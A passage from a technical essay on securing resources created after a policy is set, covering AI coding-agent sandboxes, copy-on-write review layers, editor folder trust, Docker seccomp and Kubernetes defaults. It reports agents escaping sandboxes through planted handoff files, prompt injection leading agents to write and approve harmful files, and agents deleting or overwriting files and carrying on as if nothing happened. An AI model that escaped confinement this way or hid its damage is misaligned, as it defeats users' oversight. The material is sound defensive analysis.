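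A more serious problem is that Ana will run the program the compiler puts in `build`, and it will run with her full authority. The program is a handoff file, and the policy has to let the agent create it. Declaring output folders stops dangerous files from appearing outside them, but the program in `build` can still be dangerous.

### Object capabilities

Landlock controls what a confined process may do, but an unconfined program can still find a new file by its path. In an *object-capability* system, programs have no shared set of names through which to find objects. A program can use an object only if it holds a *reference* to it, which both identifies the object and carries the right to use it. Mark Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), gives four ways of getting a reference:

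- Initial conditions: the program already held the reference when the system started.
- Parenthood: the program created the object and so received the first reference to it.
- Endowment: the program's creator gave it the reference when creating it.
- Introduction: another program, which held references to both the program and the object, passed on the reference to the object.

Only the creator of a new object can reach it until the creator passes on a reference. This solves the confidentiality problem from the first section, in which a tool saves an access token an hour into the session. The agent can't read the token because nobody has given the agent a reference to it, so nobody had to predict the token's name or location or write a rule for it.

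The protection depends on where the creator puts the object. A reference to a folder normally gives access to everything in it, so if the agent has a reference to `project` and Ana saves a password in `project/.env`, the agent can access the password. She would still have to keep her secrets somewhere the agent has no reference to.

The model doesn't solve the integrity problem when the agent is the creator. The agent can create a settings file, receive the first reference to it, fill it with harmful commands and put it in a folder that it shares with a trusted program. The rules allow each step because they govern who can reach an object, not whether its contents deserve trust.

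A designer of capability systems would probably reply that the problem is that the trusted program searches a shared folder for its settings. Ana could instead give the program a reference to her own settings file at startup, so that it would ignore any other file with the same name. This would work in the running example, but git, editors and Python tools also find their configuration by name, and the developers of an agent sandbox can't rewrite all of them.

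A Linux file descriptor is similar to a reference. Landlock doesn't apply its file restrictions to files that a process opened before the restrictions took effect, so a launcher can open a single file and pass it to the agent without granting access to the folder. Commey's macOS prototype goes further. The agent's own process can't open files in the workspace and has to request each one from a broker through a socket. When a request needs a person's approval, the approval covers one file and the agent can use it only once. The requests still contain paths, so the broker also needs rules about names.

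### What the restriction costs

The main objection to declared places is that ordinary tools create files in many locations. Compilers, test runners and package managers write caches, logs and lock files, often in the middle of the project. Chikunov found that build scripts from other projects didn't reliably use the temporary directory they were given. Developers who have to declare every location may soon declare the whole project, or turn the sandbox off.

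Very short lists do badly in tests, as Joos and Pradel's fixed profile did when they used it without the model. One of its problems was that the agent couldn't save its changes, and a declared output folder would ease that.

Commey measured a less extreme design. The prototype isn't a pure example of declared places, since the agent may create most kinds of file in the workspace, but it is stricter than the usual agent sandbox. Commey tried 74 attacks against it and against a combination of a tool allow-list and an ordinary command sandbox:

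| Measure | Allow-list and command sandbox | Commey's prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 56 of 74 | 2 of 74, with 14 more held for a person to review |

On harmless work, the prototype completed 43 of 46 single operations, with 8 approval prompts, but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. These results are consistent because one refused step can make a whole workflow fail. If each step succeeded 43 times out of 46 and the steps were independent, a ten-step workflow would succeed only about half the time. Speed was a smaller problem, since programs that the broker started took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer than usual.

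A refused operation can also lead to another prompt, which adds to the loss of attention that Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. Prompts fell 84% after Anthropic introduced its sandbox, which supports fixed boundaries over repeated questions, but that sandbox lets the agent write to the project. Making the project read-only would probably bring some of the prompts back. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude Code may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. A build that can't create its output folder could end in such a prompt, and a user who approves it removes every sandbox restriction from that command, not just the one that blocked the folder. Developers who make the project read-only should set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` so that Claude Code can't offer to rerun commands outside the sandbox.

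Anthropic addresses this drawback by letting developers define the boundary once, so the agent can work freely inside it. If a tool needs to write to a folder outside that boundary, developers can add the folder to the `allowWrite` setting, which Anthropic recommends over running the tool outside the sandbox. One entry, such as `/tmp/build`, then covers every file the tool later creates there.

Anthropic warns developers against allowing writes to shell configuration files or to folders containing commands that other users and programs run. Claude Code combines the entries from the administrator's, the user's and the project's settings, so a project can add writable folders to a list the developer thought was complete.

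In a reply to Chikunov, Salaün suggested another way to reduce the burden, by giving each stage of a job its own sandbox. A command could write to the package folder but not the source code while installing packages, and only to a results folder while running tests. Each stage would then need only a short list of writable folders, and none would need write access to the whole project. This suits coding agents well because Codex already builds a new sandbox for every command, but somebody still has to decide which stage each command belongs to.

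## Letting the agent create files and reviewing them before use

Even with a short list of declared places, Ana runs the compiled program in `project/build`. The fifth approach lets the agent create any file and checks files before they are used. A new `settings.json` does nothing until Claude Code reads it, so Ana can remove it before then. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that, over several months, Pillar Security used handoff files to get past the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

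Reviewing a file after it is created also allows a better-informed decision. A rule written in advance can usually match only a file's name or location, and a harmless `settings.json` has the same name as a dangerous one. A reviewer can open the finished file and see whether it changes the colour theme or runs a command. Meanwhile, the agent works without interruption, and git and the compiler can create files wherever they need to. The method protects only integrity, though, because Ana can discard a bad file but can't make a password secret again after the agent has read it.

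### Writing to a layer above the project

To keep new files away from trusted programs until the review, a sandbox can use *copy-on-write*, which works as follows for `project`:

1. The sandbox places an empty, writable layer over the real folder and gives the agent the combined view.
2. When the agent reads `app.py`, it gets the real file, because the layer has no version of its own.
3. When the agent edits `app.py`, the sandbox copies the file into the layer and applies the edit to the copy.
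4. When the agent creates `settings.json`, the file exists only in the layer. When it deletes `README.md`, the layer records the deletion and hides the file from the agent, but the real file stays where it is.
5. After the agent finishes, the sandbox lists every file that the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted.
6. Ana merges the changes into `project` or drops them.

Until the last step, her editor, git and any copy of Claude Code outside the sandbox still read the old version of the project. Nobody has to predict the new file's name, because any resource the agent creates later appears in the list as an addition.

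Linux includes a filesystem of this kind, OverlayFS, but it suits agents poorly. Renaming a file from the real folder normally copies the whole file into the layer. A single layer also mixes the effects of all the agent's commands, so undoing one command requires a separate layer for each. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, could not stack more than about 50 such layers in OverlayFS.

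### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues first analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting and other writes made up 44% of the operations, deletion 39% and leaking secrets 17%. Where the reports gave enough detail, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, and in 68% the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

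These reports strongly support an undo function but provide less evidence about planted files. Prompt injection contributed to only 21 of the 290. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known, but people don't report harm they never discover, so the sample probably misses many handoff files. It does contain a few, such as the editor security settings that some agents changed when they had free access to the project.

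YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, covers the whole machine because 42% of the harm reached files outside the project. It stores the contents of new and changed files under numbers and keeps a separate tree that records which contents belong at which path. A rename therefore changes only the tree and copies no file contents. A journal records each change.

After every command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try again. At the end of the session the user commits the remaining changes, aborts them or leaves them for later. The agent can't commit its own work, because the kernel refuses such requests from any process inside the agent's view.

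YoloFS uses access rules for secrets instead. Each path follows the rule of the nearest directory above it that has one. By default, YoloFS asks the user before a command reads from the home directory, including files saved there later. In the tests, operations inside the project needed no permission, so Ana would have to add a rule for a new `project/.env`.

Zhong and colleagues ran two tests. The first used 11 routine commands, such as a code formatter or an installer, that secretly deleted or overwrote files. The second used 112 simple file operations.

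| Set-up | Result on the 11 harmful commands | Routine tasks solved | User interactions per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent undid the damage in 8 and left 3 for the user to judge | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 10 did damage; agent asked first in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Agent asked to leave the sandbox in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 10 did damage; agent asked first in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
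| Gemini CLI | 9 did damage; 2 failed to run | 75% | 2.2 |

The agent did well when the damage didn't fit the task. It noticed that a linter, a tool that checks code for mistakes, had deleted two files, and it undid the deletion because this was unusual. The three changes it accepted came from a deployment script that deleted the source folder and two tools that reset configuration files. Claude judged the installer's new configuration "safe and expected for a dependency installation". It could easily judge a harmful `settings.json` from an installer the same way.

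The results are therefore stronger evidence for self-correction of accidents than for review of new files. None of the 11 commands planted a handoff file. Users could have rejected the three remaining changes, but no person took part in the reviews, so the results don't show whether they would have. The interaction counts also leave out the final review, which is the main work YoloFS requires of its users.

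Speed shouldn't be an obstacle to using YoloFS. It read and wrote a large file about as fast as an ordinary Linux filesystem, while OverlayFS had 12% to 23% lower throughput except on uncached reads. In a test based on real Linux kernel development, YoloFS added only 3.5 seconds, the time it took to commit more than 100,000 files.

### Sandlock

YoloFS is a kernel filesystem, so installing it requires administrator rights. Sandlock, the Landlock-based sandbox by Wang and Zheng, offers a copy-on-write layer that doesn't need these rights. A supervising process receives the command's file operations through seccomp, redirects writes to a separate directory, and merges that directory with the real one when the command lists or reads files.

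When the command exits, Sandlock can merge the captured changes, discard them or keep them for inspection, depending on the policy. Ana needs the third option, because choosing merging in advance would let new files reach `project` without review. Sandlock also has a dry-run mode that previews the changes, but if she then runs the command again to apply them, it may produce different files, especially if it downloads something.

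Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds of startup time to a command, and Docker took 44 times as long from start to finish in the same test. The database program Redis ran at nearly full speed. Both results are encouraging for an agent that runs hundreds of short commands, but the Redis test used Sandlock's default static rules, so it doesn't measure how much the layer slows a program down. Network messages that pass through the supervisor took about 35 microseconds longer per round trip. If each file operation were delayed by the same amount, a build that makes a million of them would take 35 seconds longer.

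Wang and Zheng also tested ten cases in which the sandbox should allow or block something, and it behaved correctly in all ten. None of the cases involved merging or discarding captured files. Sandlock can use a separate filesystem called BranchFS instead of the supervisor, but in Zhong and colleagues' tests BranchFS wrote about 85% more slowly than the ordinary filesystem, and a bug stopped it partway through the kernel test.

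Discarding the layer doesn't undo anything the command did over the network. If a test script sends a password to a stranger and also writes a suspicious file, Ana can delete only the file. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the user accepts the changes, though many commands can't continue without a reply to their first request.

### Virtual machines and shared folders

A virtual machine runs its own operating system kernel, so a fault in the agent's kernel doesn't directly expose the developer's. Docker runs each sandboxed agent in a small one. How much this helps with handoff files depends on how the agent gets the project, and Docker's *Isolation layers* describes three ways:

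| Mode | Where a new `settings.json` goes | Can the agent read `project/.env`? |
|---|---|---|
| No shared folder | Into the virtual machine only | No |
| Direct mount | Into Ana's project, immediately | Yes |
| Clone | Into a private copy, until Ana fetches and merges a commit that contains it | Yes |

Docker's `sbx run` command uses a direct mount by default. The agent then runs on a separate kernel from Ana's machine but writes directly to her working folder, including to git hooks, editor tasks and `.claude`. If a file in the folder is a hard link to one outside it, the agent can change that one too. For new handoff files, a direct mount gives less protection than a bubblewrap sandbox with placeholders, although the virtual machine protects the rest of the computer better.

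Docker tells users to treat the changed files like a contribution from a stranger and to review them before building, committing or opening the project in an editor. Running `git diff` isn't enough for this review, because it omits hooks, which Docker recommends listing separately, and new files that nobody has added to git yet. Ana can find the new files with `git status --ignored`, including any that the project has told git to ignore.

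Clone mode is much better suited to review. Docker mounts the repository read-only, and the agent works on a copy inside the virtual machine. Ana fetches the agent's commits and can read them before they change her working files. Fetching doesn't copy hooks from the agent's repository, because git doesn't include them in commits. It does copy any `settings.json` the agent has committed, so Ana still has to read the changes. The read-only mount also includes files that git ignores, so the agent can still read `.env`. It should also be able to read a password that she adds during the session.

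Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally ran entirely in a virtual machine with the user's chosen folder mounted inside. Anthropic later moved the agent out because the product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Shell commands still run inside the virtual machine, but according to Anthropic, the agent now reads and writes files in connected folders directly on the user's computer, under permission rules in the application. One of Cowork's mount settings allows writing but not deleting. This setting would prevent many of the accidents in Zhong and colleagues' reports, but apparently not the creation of a handoff file.

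### Editors that ask before trusting a folder

The program that reads a file can also make the check itself. According to Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust*, the editor opens an unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode, which blocks or limits tasks, debugging, terminals, extensions and AI agents. The user can read the files before deciding whether to trust the folder. The Zed editor doesn't apply a project's settings, or start the language servers and other tools those settings specify, until the user trusts the folder. IBM's *Workspace trust* describes a similar check in the AI editor Bob.

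This works well for a repository that already contains a dangerous file when Ana clones it, but it does little about files that her agent creates. Agents in Visual Studio Code run only in trusted folders, so by the time an agent can write `.vscode/tasks.json`, Ana has already trusted the folder, which lets the editor run the file. The editors also remember her decision. Bob asks only once per folder, and in Zed, trusting a parent folder can cover "all current and potential directory worktrees" below it (Zed's term for folders or files that the user opens). If Ana trusts a folder on Monday after reading everything in it, the editor will also trust a file added on Friday that she has never seen.

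Programs could avoid this by attaching the user's approval to a file's contents. The command-line tool direnv, which loads environment settings for each folder, ignores a new `.envrc` file until the user approves it, and requires approval again whenever the contents change. If Claude Code treated project settings that way, a new `settings.json` would have no effect until Ana approved it, whoever created it. She would also have to approve her own edits, but that seems a minor inconvenience for files that people rarely change.

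### Marks that stay with a file

Operating systems can also mark a file to show where it came from. On Windows, browsers and mail programs attach the Mark of the Web to downloads, and macOS has a similar quarantine attribute. Both systems can then warn the user before opening a marked program. But a shell command that creates `settings.json` normally doesn't add the Mark of the Web, and a file that the agent downloads with `curl` usually lacks it too. Marks can also be lost when someone copies a file to a USB stick whose filesystem can't store them, or unpacks a marked archive with a program that doesn't copy the mark to the extracted files.

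Windows integrity levels protect new files more reliably. Windows ranks processes and files as low, medium, high or system, and ordinary users' programs run at medium. Microsoft says a process can't write to a file above its own level, even if the file's access control list allows it. Digital Detective, a forensics company, says anything a low-integrity process creates automatically gets a low label. If Ana's agent ran at low integrity in a project folder with a low label, Windows would label each new file low, whatever its name.

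Windows also uses the label when it starts a program. A new process gets the lower of the user's level and the program file's level, according to Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control*. In an example from Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design*, a user at medium integrity starts a calculator program with a low label, and the calculator runs at low integrity. This would keep the compiled program in `project/build` from changing Ana's medium-integrity files when she started it, although the default rules would still let it read them.

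The label wouldn't help with `settings.json`. Claude Code acts on the settings, its program file has a medium label, and by default Windows doesn't stop a medium process from reading a file labeled low. Claude Code would have to check the label itself and refuse to apply the settings. Scripts have the same problem, because Windows goes by the label on the interpreter, not on the script.

Copying usually removes the protection. Windows treats a file without a label as medium, so if Ana uses her own programs to copy a low file to an ordinary folder, the copy will normally count as medium. Using git to check out the agent's work in that folder has the same effect, because git creates new files. Bringing the agent's work into the trusted project therefore removes the evidence of who made it.

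A layer hides the file from programs outside it, so it doesn't need their cooperation. Folder trust works only if every program that reads the folder respects it. This can fail even within one editor, as Visual Studio Code warns that a malicious extension can ignore Restricted Mode.

### When nobody reads the list

This protection ends when Ana merges. If she accepts the list without reading it, `settings.json` ends up in the project as if the agent had written it there directly. Nobody will read the 100,000 entries from the kernel test, and one additional configuration file would be hard to spot even among a few hundred. In a post on Docker's blog, one user describes checking results without looking at individual file changes and admits that they would not have noticed a modified git hook.

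Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Wang and Zheng tested how often reviewers miss such a file. Approval fatigue makes it hard to be optimistic, but Ana is better placed to decide in a final review than at permission prompts. She makes one decision at the end instead of dozens along the way, and she sees which files changed instead of guessing from a command.

She can also shorten the list. Most entries in a large build are compiler output, which she can discard and rebuild from the source files she has reviewed. Rebuilding takes extra time, but it also replaces the agent's compiled program with her own. A review tool could then list new configuration files, hooks and scripts first, provided its developers know which files those are.

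Having the agent check its own changes is convenient, and it caught most of the accidents in Zhong and colleagues' test. But it is a poor defence against prompt injection, because the text that led the agent to write a file may also lead it to approve the file.

If Ana opens the agent's copy in an editor that trusts the folder, the editor may run a new task before she has read it. She can avoid this by viewing the changes as plain text or by opening the copy in Restricted Mode, provided the copy isn't inside a folder she has already trusted.

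A deny rule is still safer than a review for the few files that a user never wants the agent to create, such as `settings.json`. YoloFS can apply both, because its rules work on paths and its layer collects the agent's other changes for review.

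## New containers, pods and namespaces

A coding agent works in one folder, but Ana's finished web application will probably run in containers on a group of servers. A *container* is a set of processes with its own view of the filesystem, the process list and the network, running on the host's kernel. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, puts one or more of them into a *pod* with a single network address. It sorts pods into *namespaces*, named sections of a *cluster*, the group of machines it manages. These namespaces are unrelated to the kernel's mount and user namespaces. Every software update replaces pods with new ones, so a few weeks after a policy is set, most of the pods in a busy cluster are newer than the policy.

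### Two kinds of list in Docker

Docker uses a deny-list for sensitive kernel files and an allow-list for system calls, so when a new kernel adds one of each, a container can access the new file by default but can't make the new system call.

Linux exposes much of its internal state as files under `/proc` and `/sys`. Containers need some of these files, so Docker provides both directories and hides the sensitive parts by placing a mount over each one. GitLab's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025) describes this technique, which is similar to bubblewrap's masks. The default list in Docker's source code has 12 fixed paths, plus a directory of temperature data for each processor core. If a new kernel adds a sensitive file elsewhere, containers can read it until Docker's developers extend the list.

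One example is `/sys/devices/virtual/powercap`, a directory that reports the processor's energy use. Linux 3.13 added it in January 2014. By 2019 it was clear that an attacker could use the readings against the processor's encryption features, according to */sys/devices/virtual/powercap accessible by default to containers* (2023), an entry in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities. Linux 5.10 restricted the readings to the root user, but root in a container is normally treated as root on the host. Docker masked the directory, hiding it from containers, in versions 24.0.7, 23.0.8 and 20.10.27. The advisory was published on 30 October 2023, almost ten years after Linux added the directory.

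Docker made the second addition on 19 March 2025, when version 28.0.2 masked information about thermal interrupts, according to Docker (2025). In *Mask Linux thermal interrupt info in /proc and /sys*, saschagrunert (2025) proposed the same change for Kubernetes and named the paths, `/proc/interrupts` and the `thermal_throttle` directory of each core. The reason was an advisory, GHSA-6fw5-f8r9-fgfm, about a possible attack that infers secrets from temperature data. `/proc/interrupts` is older than Docker, so the developers had learned something new about an old file. They had also overlooked an old path before, since Docker left `/proc/acpi` open from version 1.11 and a container could use it to switch the host's Bluetooth on or off, according to Rapid7 (2018).

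Masking a path late can break programs that already use it. According to Red Hat's *Changed access to Linux thermal and interrupt info*, some partners' network software had permission problems after Kubernetes 1.33.4 adopted the thermal masks, and nobody had documented the change.

Docker's background service builds its list of paths to hide from containers only once, when it first needs the list, and includes a processor core's temperature directory only if that directory exists at the time. If an administrator later switches on a core that was off, containers can probably read that core's temperature data until Docker restarts.

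### What refusing new system calls has broken

Docker filters system calls with a seccomp profile that lists the allowed calls. The default profile blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls, according to Docker. A call that Linux adds later won't be on the list, so the filter will refuse it.

In 2021 this stopped some programs from starting threads. A new version of glibc, the library most Linux programs use to call the kernel, had begun using a new call named `clone3`. Older kernels without `clone3` return the error `ENOSYS` (the call doesn't exist), and glibc then falls back to the older `clone`. Docker's filter instead returned `EPERM` (the call isn't permitted), which glibc treated as a fatal error. Docker's developers couldn't simply allow `clone3`, because its options are in a block of memory that the filter can't read. The fix in GitHub's *[20.10 backport] seccomp* makes the filter return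 `ENOSYS` for `clone3`, so programs fall back to `clone`, whose options the filter can check.

Similar failures affected programs built with another library, musl, and programs using the newer calls `faccessat2` and `close_range`. In the GitHub discussion *seccomp filter should return ENOSYS for unknown syscalls*, justincormack suggested listing only the calls to block, even though new calls would then be allowed. Other participants wanted to keep the allow-list and return `ENOSYS` for unknown calls. The filter would then behave like an older kernel, which programs can already run on. This seems the better solution, since it keeps new calls blocked and removes most of the breakage.

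Docker still has to extend its list when programs need the new calls themselves. Version 28.2.0 of May 2025 added 12.

The two lists are a fair test of the argument for default deny. Users noticed the missing `clone3` within months because their programs failed, while the powercap files stayed readable for years without causing users any trouble. But blocked system calls also led some users to remove protection. One project got around the `close_range` failure by running its container in privileged mode, which turns off far more than the filter. Landlock avoids these failures because it leaves undeclared operations unrestricted.

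An allow-list can also contain entries that are too broad. Docker allowed the `socket` call, which creates many kinds of socket, including one (`AF_ALG`) that gives access to the kernel's encryption code. On 29 April 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw in that code that could give an attacker in a container root access in that container and affect other containers on the host. Docker blocked `AF_ALG` sockets two days later. It also blocked an older call, `socketcall`, because the filter can't check which socket type that call requests. According to Docker (2026), this cut off many 32-bit programs from the network. Version 29.4.3 allowed `socketcall` again and added rules to AppArmor and SELinux, which check the socket type when the kernel creates the socket. Hosts that use neither system are less protected.

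In November 2026, Docker version 29.10.0 also blocked a group of obsolete socket types, according to Docker's *release notes* (2026). Docker's developers now maintain a deny-list inside one entry of the allow-list.

### Disks mounted after a service starts

systemd, the program that starts background services on most Linux systems, can restrict a service to parts of the filesystem. Suppose a reporting service has the setting `ReadOnlyPaths=/srv`. The service can't change anything in `/srv`, including files that other programs add there later. But if an administrator then mounts a backup disk at `/srv/archive`, the disk also appears in the service's view, and it is writable if it is writable on the host. Arch Linux's copy of the systemd manual says that the restriction doesn't extend to mounts "that are created later on" and therefore "does not offer full protection".

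systemd marks existing mounts as read-only when the service starts, so the setting doesn't cover a disk mounted later. The administrator can mount the disk read-only, or restart the service after mounting it so that systemd applies the setting to the new mount. Another option is to cover `/srv` with an empty filesystem and put back only the directories the service needs. A disk mounted elsewhere under `/srv` should then stay hidden from the service.

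The same settings can also fail to cover a path that is first created after the service starts. If an administrator puts a minus sign before a path that doesn't exist, systemd ignores the entry and starts the service normally. If the path lies in a writable area, the service can then create it without the restriction applying. Without the minus sign, the service fails to start, which is inconvenient, but the administrator finds out that the path is missing.

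### Network policies and a second namespace

In Kubernetes, a pod normally accepts connections from every other pod in the cluster. A *network policy* can restrict this. It belongs to one namespace and selects pods there by their labels, which are short tags such as `app: db`. For incoming traffic from other pods, the rule is:

accept a connection to pod *p* if no incoming-traffic policy selects *p*, or if at least one that selects *p* allows the connection

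A Kubernetes pod's network traffic is unrestricted until a network policy selects the pod. A policy for pods labelled `app: db` also covers a database pod that starts next month, but only if someone gives it that label. An empty pod selector avoids this problem by selecting every pod in the namespace.

Suppose Ana's application runs in a namespace named `shop`, and on Monday she applies this policy:

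```
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny-incoming
  namespace: shop
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress"]
```

One policy selects every pod in the `shop` namespace and allows no incoming connections. A second policy lets the `web` pod reach the `db` pod. On Tuesday Ana adds a `cache` pod to `shop`. On Wednesday a colleague creates a namespace named `reports` and starts a database there containing a copy of the customer data.

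| Pod | Created | Connections from other pods |
|---|---|---|
| `db` in `shop` | Before the policy | Only from `web` |
| `cache` in `shop` | Tuesday | None, until Ana writes a policy that allows some |
| `report-db` in `reports` | Wednesday | All |

Ana didn't have to do anything to protect `cache`. But her policy exists only in `shop`, so `report-db` accepts connections from the whole cluster. The policy also doesn't stop pods in `shop` from connecting to `report-db`, because it covers only incoming traffic. An attacker who takes over the `web` pod can therefore try to reach the customer data in `report-db`, even though both the original database and its namespace have a policy.

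An empty selector can also open access to later resources. A rule that allows incoming traffic can use a selector to limit which namespaces the traffic may come from, and an empty selector matches all of them. If Ana used one to let `reports` read from `db`, she would also admit traffic from every namespace created later. She should name `reports` in the selector instead.

Kubernetes stores network policies, but a network plugin enforces them. If the plugin doesn't support them, Kubernetes still accepts a policy without an error, and every pod stays open.

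### Network policies for the whole cluster

The Kubernetes documentation lists default policies for all namespaces among the things that ordinary network policies cannot provide. To fill this gap, the project's network group designed two cluster-wide types. `AdminNetworkPolicy` sets rules that namespaces can't override, and `BaselineAdminNetworkPolicy` sets defaults for pods that no ordinary policy selects. The group later merged them into a single type, `ClusterNetworkPolicy`, with two tiers:

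1. Rules in the Admin tier come first. They can accept a connection, deny it or pass the decision on.
2. If they don't decide, the ordinary policies in the namespace apply to any pod they select.
3. If no ordinary policy selects the pod, the rules in the Baseline tier apply.

A Baseline-tier rule that denied incoming traffic, with an empty namespace selector, would have protected `report-db` from the start. Ana's colleague could still have opened it to chosen pods with an ordinary policy. The same rule in the Admin tier would override every team's own policies, so that tier is better for narrow bans that should have no exceptions. In either tier, the administrator has to exempt system services, or pods could no longer reach the cluster's name server and most applications would fail.

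In early 2026, `ClusterNetworkPolicy` was still in alpha, so its format could change. Administrators had to install it separately, and it worked only with network plugins that supported it. Two popular plugins, Calico and Cilium, have their own cluster-wide policies, called `GlobalNetworkPolicy` and `CiliumClusterwideNetworkPolicy`. These are more established and can already cover namespaces created after the policy, but an administrator who changes plugins has to rewrite them.

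### Pod Security admission

A network policy doesn't limit what a pod may do on its host machine. A pod's configuration can specify root access to the host or a mount of the host's filesystem. Kubernetes checks these settings with *Pod Security admission*, which has three levels. `privileged` allows everything, `baseline` blocks the best-known ways of gaining extra power over the host, and `restricted` also requires precautions such as not running as root.

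The administrator chooses a level by putting a label on a namespace:

```
pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: baseline
```

Kubernetes then rejects any new pod in that namespace that breaks the rules. Two similar labels only produce warnings or log entries. A new namespace without a label gets the cluster's default level, which is `privileged` unless somebody has changed it. Wednesday's `reports` namespace would therefore allow a pod to mount the host's filesystem, even if `shop` has the `restricted` label.

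An administrator can fix this in two ways, but only one also covers namespaces created later. The command `kubectl label namespace --all` labels only the namespaces that exist when it runs. Changing the default in the API server's configuration file covers every unlabelled namespace, old or new. Companies that rent a cluster from a cloud provider often can't edit that file, so they have to make sure each new namespace gets a label.

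The cluster-wide setting is only a default, and a label on a namespace overrides it. Anyone with permission to edit a namespace's labels can set the level back to `privileged`. Administrators should also limit that permission, particularly if teams create their own namespaces.

Raising the level does not affect pods already running. Kubernetes only checks them against the new level and warns the administrator about violations. If the `shop` namespace changes from `privileged` to `restricted` while a pod is running as root, that pod keeps its access for as long as it runs.

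An application can stop working weeks after a label change that seemed harmless. When a machine needs maintenance, Kubernetes removes its pods and creates replacements elsewhere. The `restricted` level applies to these new pods, so Kubernetes rejects any that run as root. Administrators can avoid this by trying the change with `--dry-run=server`, which shows the warnings without changing the label, and correcting the pods before applying it. Recreating the old pods also matters for security, because otherwise the longest-running pods are the least restricted.

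### Writing a policy into each new namespace

Administrators can have software add the missing label or policy. *Admission controllers* examine each request to create or change an object before Kubernetes stores the object, and some can modify the request. If someone requests a namespace named `reports`, an admission controller can add the Pod Security label to the request, so the namespace has the label from the moment it exists.

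This doesn't work as neatly for a network policy, which is a separate object inside the namespace and can't exist before it. Kyverno, a widely used policy engine for Kubernetes, can generate one for each new namespace, but several things have to happen in order:

1. Kubernetes stores the new namespace.
2. Kyverno's background controller creates a default-deny network policy in it.
3. The network plugin turns the policy into filtering rules on the machines that run the pods.

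Any pod that starts before the third step is finished accepts all traffic until then. The delay is brief when everything works, but longer if the controller is overloaded or down. Pods can routinely start this early, because deployment tools often create a namespace and its pods from the same set of files. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the API gives no way to tell exactly when the plugin has processed a policy, and whether a new policy closes existing connections depends on the plugin. A connection that another pod opens to `report-db` during the delay could therefore stay open after the policy takes effect.

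A cluster-wide network policy covers new namespaces from the start, because the network plugin has already processed the policy by the time someone creates the namespace. Where cluster-wide policies aren't available, the administrator can create each namespace and its policy before giving the team permission to start pods there. An admission controller can also reject pods in any namespace that has no network policy, although the plugin may still take a moment to apply a new policy.

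Generated policies can have the opposite problem and miss older namespaces. By default, a Kyverno generate rule applies only to namespaces created after the rule, so it would protect `reports` but leave open any older namespace that has no policy. To cover older namespaces such as `shop`, the administrator has to turn on `generateExisting`.

The admission controller may also be unavailable when somebody creates a namespace. The `failurePolicy` setting determines whether Kubernetes then refuses the request (`Fail`) or lets it through unmodified (`Ignore`). With `Ignore`, a namespace created during an outage has no label, and it stays unlabeled after the controller comes back unless somebody also checks existing namespaces. `Fail` is safer here, and it causes little disruption because people create namespaces much less often than pods.

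### Wildcards in roles

A new resource can also be exposed because an existing rule grants access too broadly, not only because no rule covers it. In Kubernetes, a *role* lists object types and the actions its holders may take on them, and an asterisk stands for all types or all actions. The Kubernetes documentation warns that such a wildcard automatically grants access to object types added later.

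New types are common because administrators can install extensions that define their own. Suppose Ana's cluster has a backup extension with a single type, `schedules`, and she wants a dashboard to display them. She gives it this rule:

```
apiGroups: ["backup.example.com"]
resources: ["*"]
verbs: ["get", "list"]
```

At that point the asterisk and the word `schedules` give the same access. The next version of the extension adds a type named `targets`, which holds the passwords for the storage servers. The dashboard can read `targets` objects as soon as they exist in a namespace where the role applies. Nobody changed the role, so a reviewer who looks only at changes to roles has no reason to recheck it.

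If Ana had written `schedules`, the dashboard couldn't read `targets`, and she would find out from an error if it needed them. That is preferable for almost every program. A wildcard makes sense for a cluster's chief administrators, who have to manage whatever gets installed. For other people, Kubernetes offers *aggregated* roles as a compromise. An aggregated role combines the rules of all roles with a certain label. When an extension adds a type, its developers can supply a labelled role for it, and holders of the aggregated role then get access automatically, but only to types deliberately included in this way.

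Roles also have a first-creation gap. Ana can let a program update only one named configuration object, but she can't restrict creation by name. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the system may not have a new object's name when it checks the role. A program with permission to create configuration objects can therefore choose any unused name, including one that another program will look for. An admission controller can close this gap because it receives the whole object, with its name, before Kubernetes stores it.

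### The level at which a default applies

A default protects future members of the level at which somebody sets it, and none above it. Ana's empty selector is a default for pods in one namespace, so it covers the next pod in `shop` but not the next namespace. A cluster-wide default covers the next namespace but not the next cluster:

| Where somebody sets the default | Later resources it covers | Later resources it misses |
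|---|---|---|
| Policy for pods labelled `app: db` in `shop` | Pods in `shop` with that label | Pods in `shop` without it |
| Policy with an empty selector in `shop` | All pods in `shop` | Pods in a new namespace |
| Cluster-wide network policy for all namespaces | Pods in every namespace | Pods in a new cluster |
| Template from which a company creates its clusters | Pods in every cluster made from the template | Pods in a cluster that somebody sets up by hand |

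The right level for a default policy depends on what people in the organisation create. If one team has a single namespace and only adds pods, a policy with an empty selector is enough. If developers can create namespaces for every experiment, the default has to be cluster-wide. If the company starts a new cluster for each customer, the default has to be in the cluster template.

Defaults set at a higher level are riskier, because they apply to more programs that their author knows nothing about. An empty selector in `shop` can break only Ana's application, but the same rule for the whole cluster can cut off the name server. This is a reason to let lower levels make exceptions, as the Baseline tier does for network traffic. There is also reason to control who can make them, because a team that can relabel its namespace can undo a Pod Security default for every pod it creates afterwards.

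## New database tables

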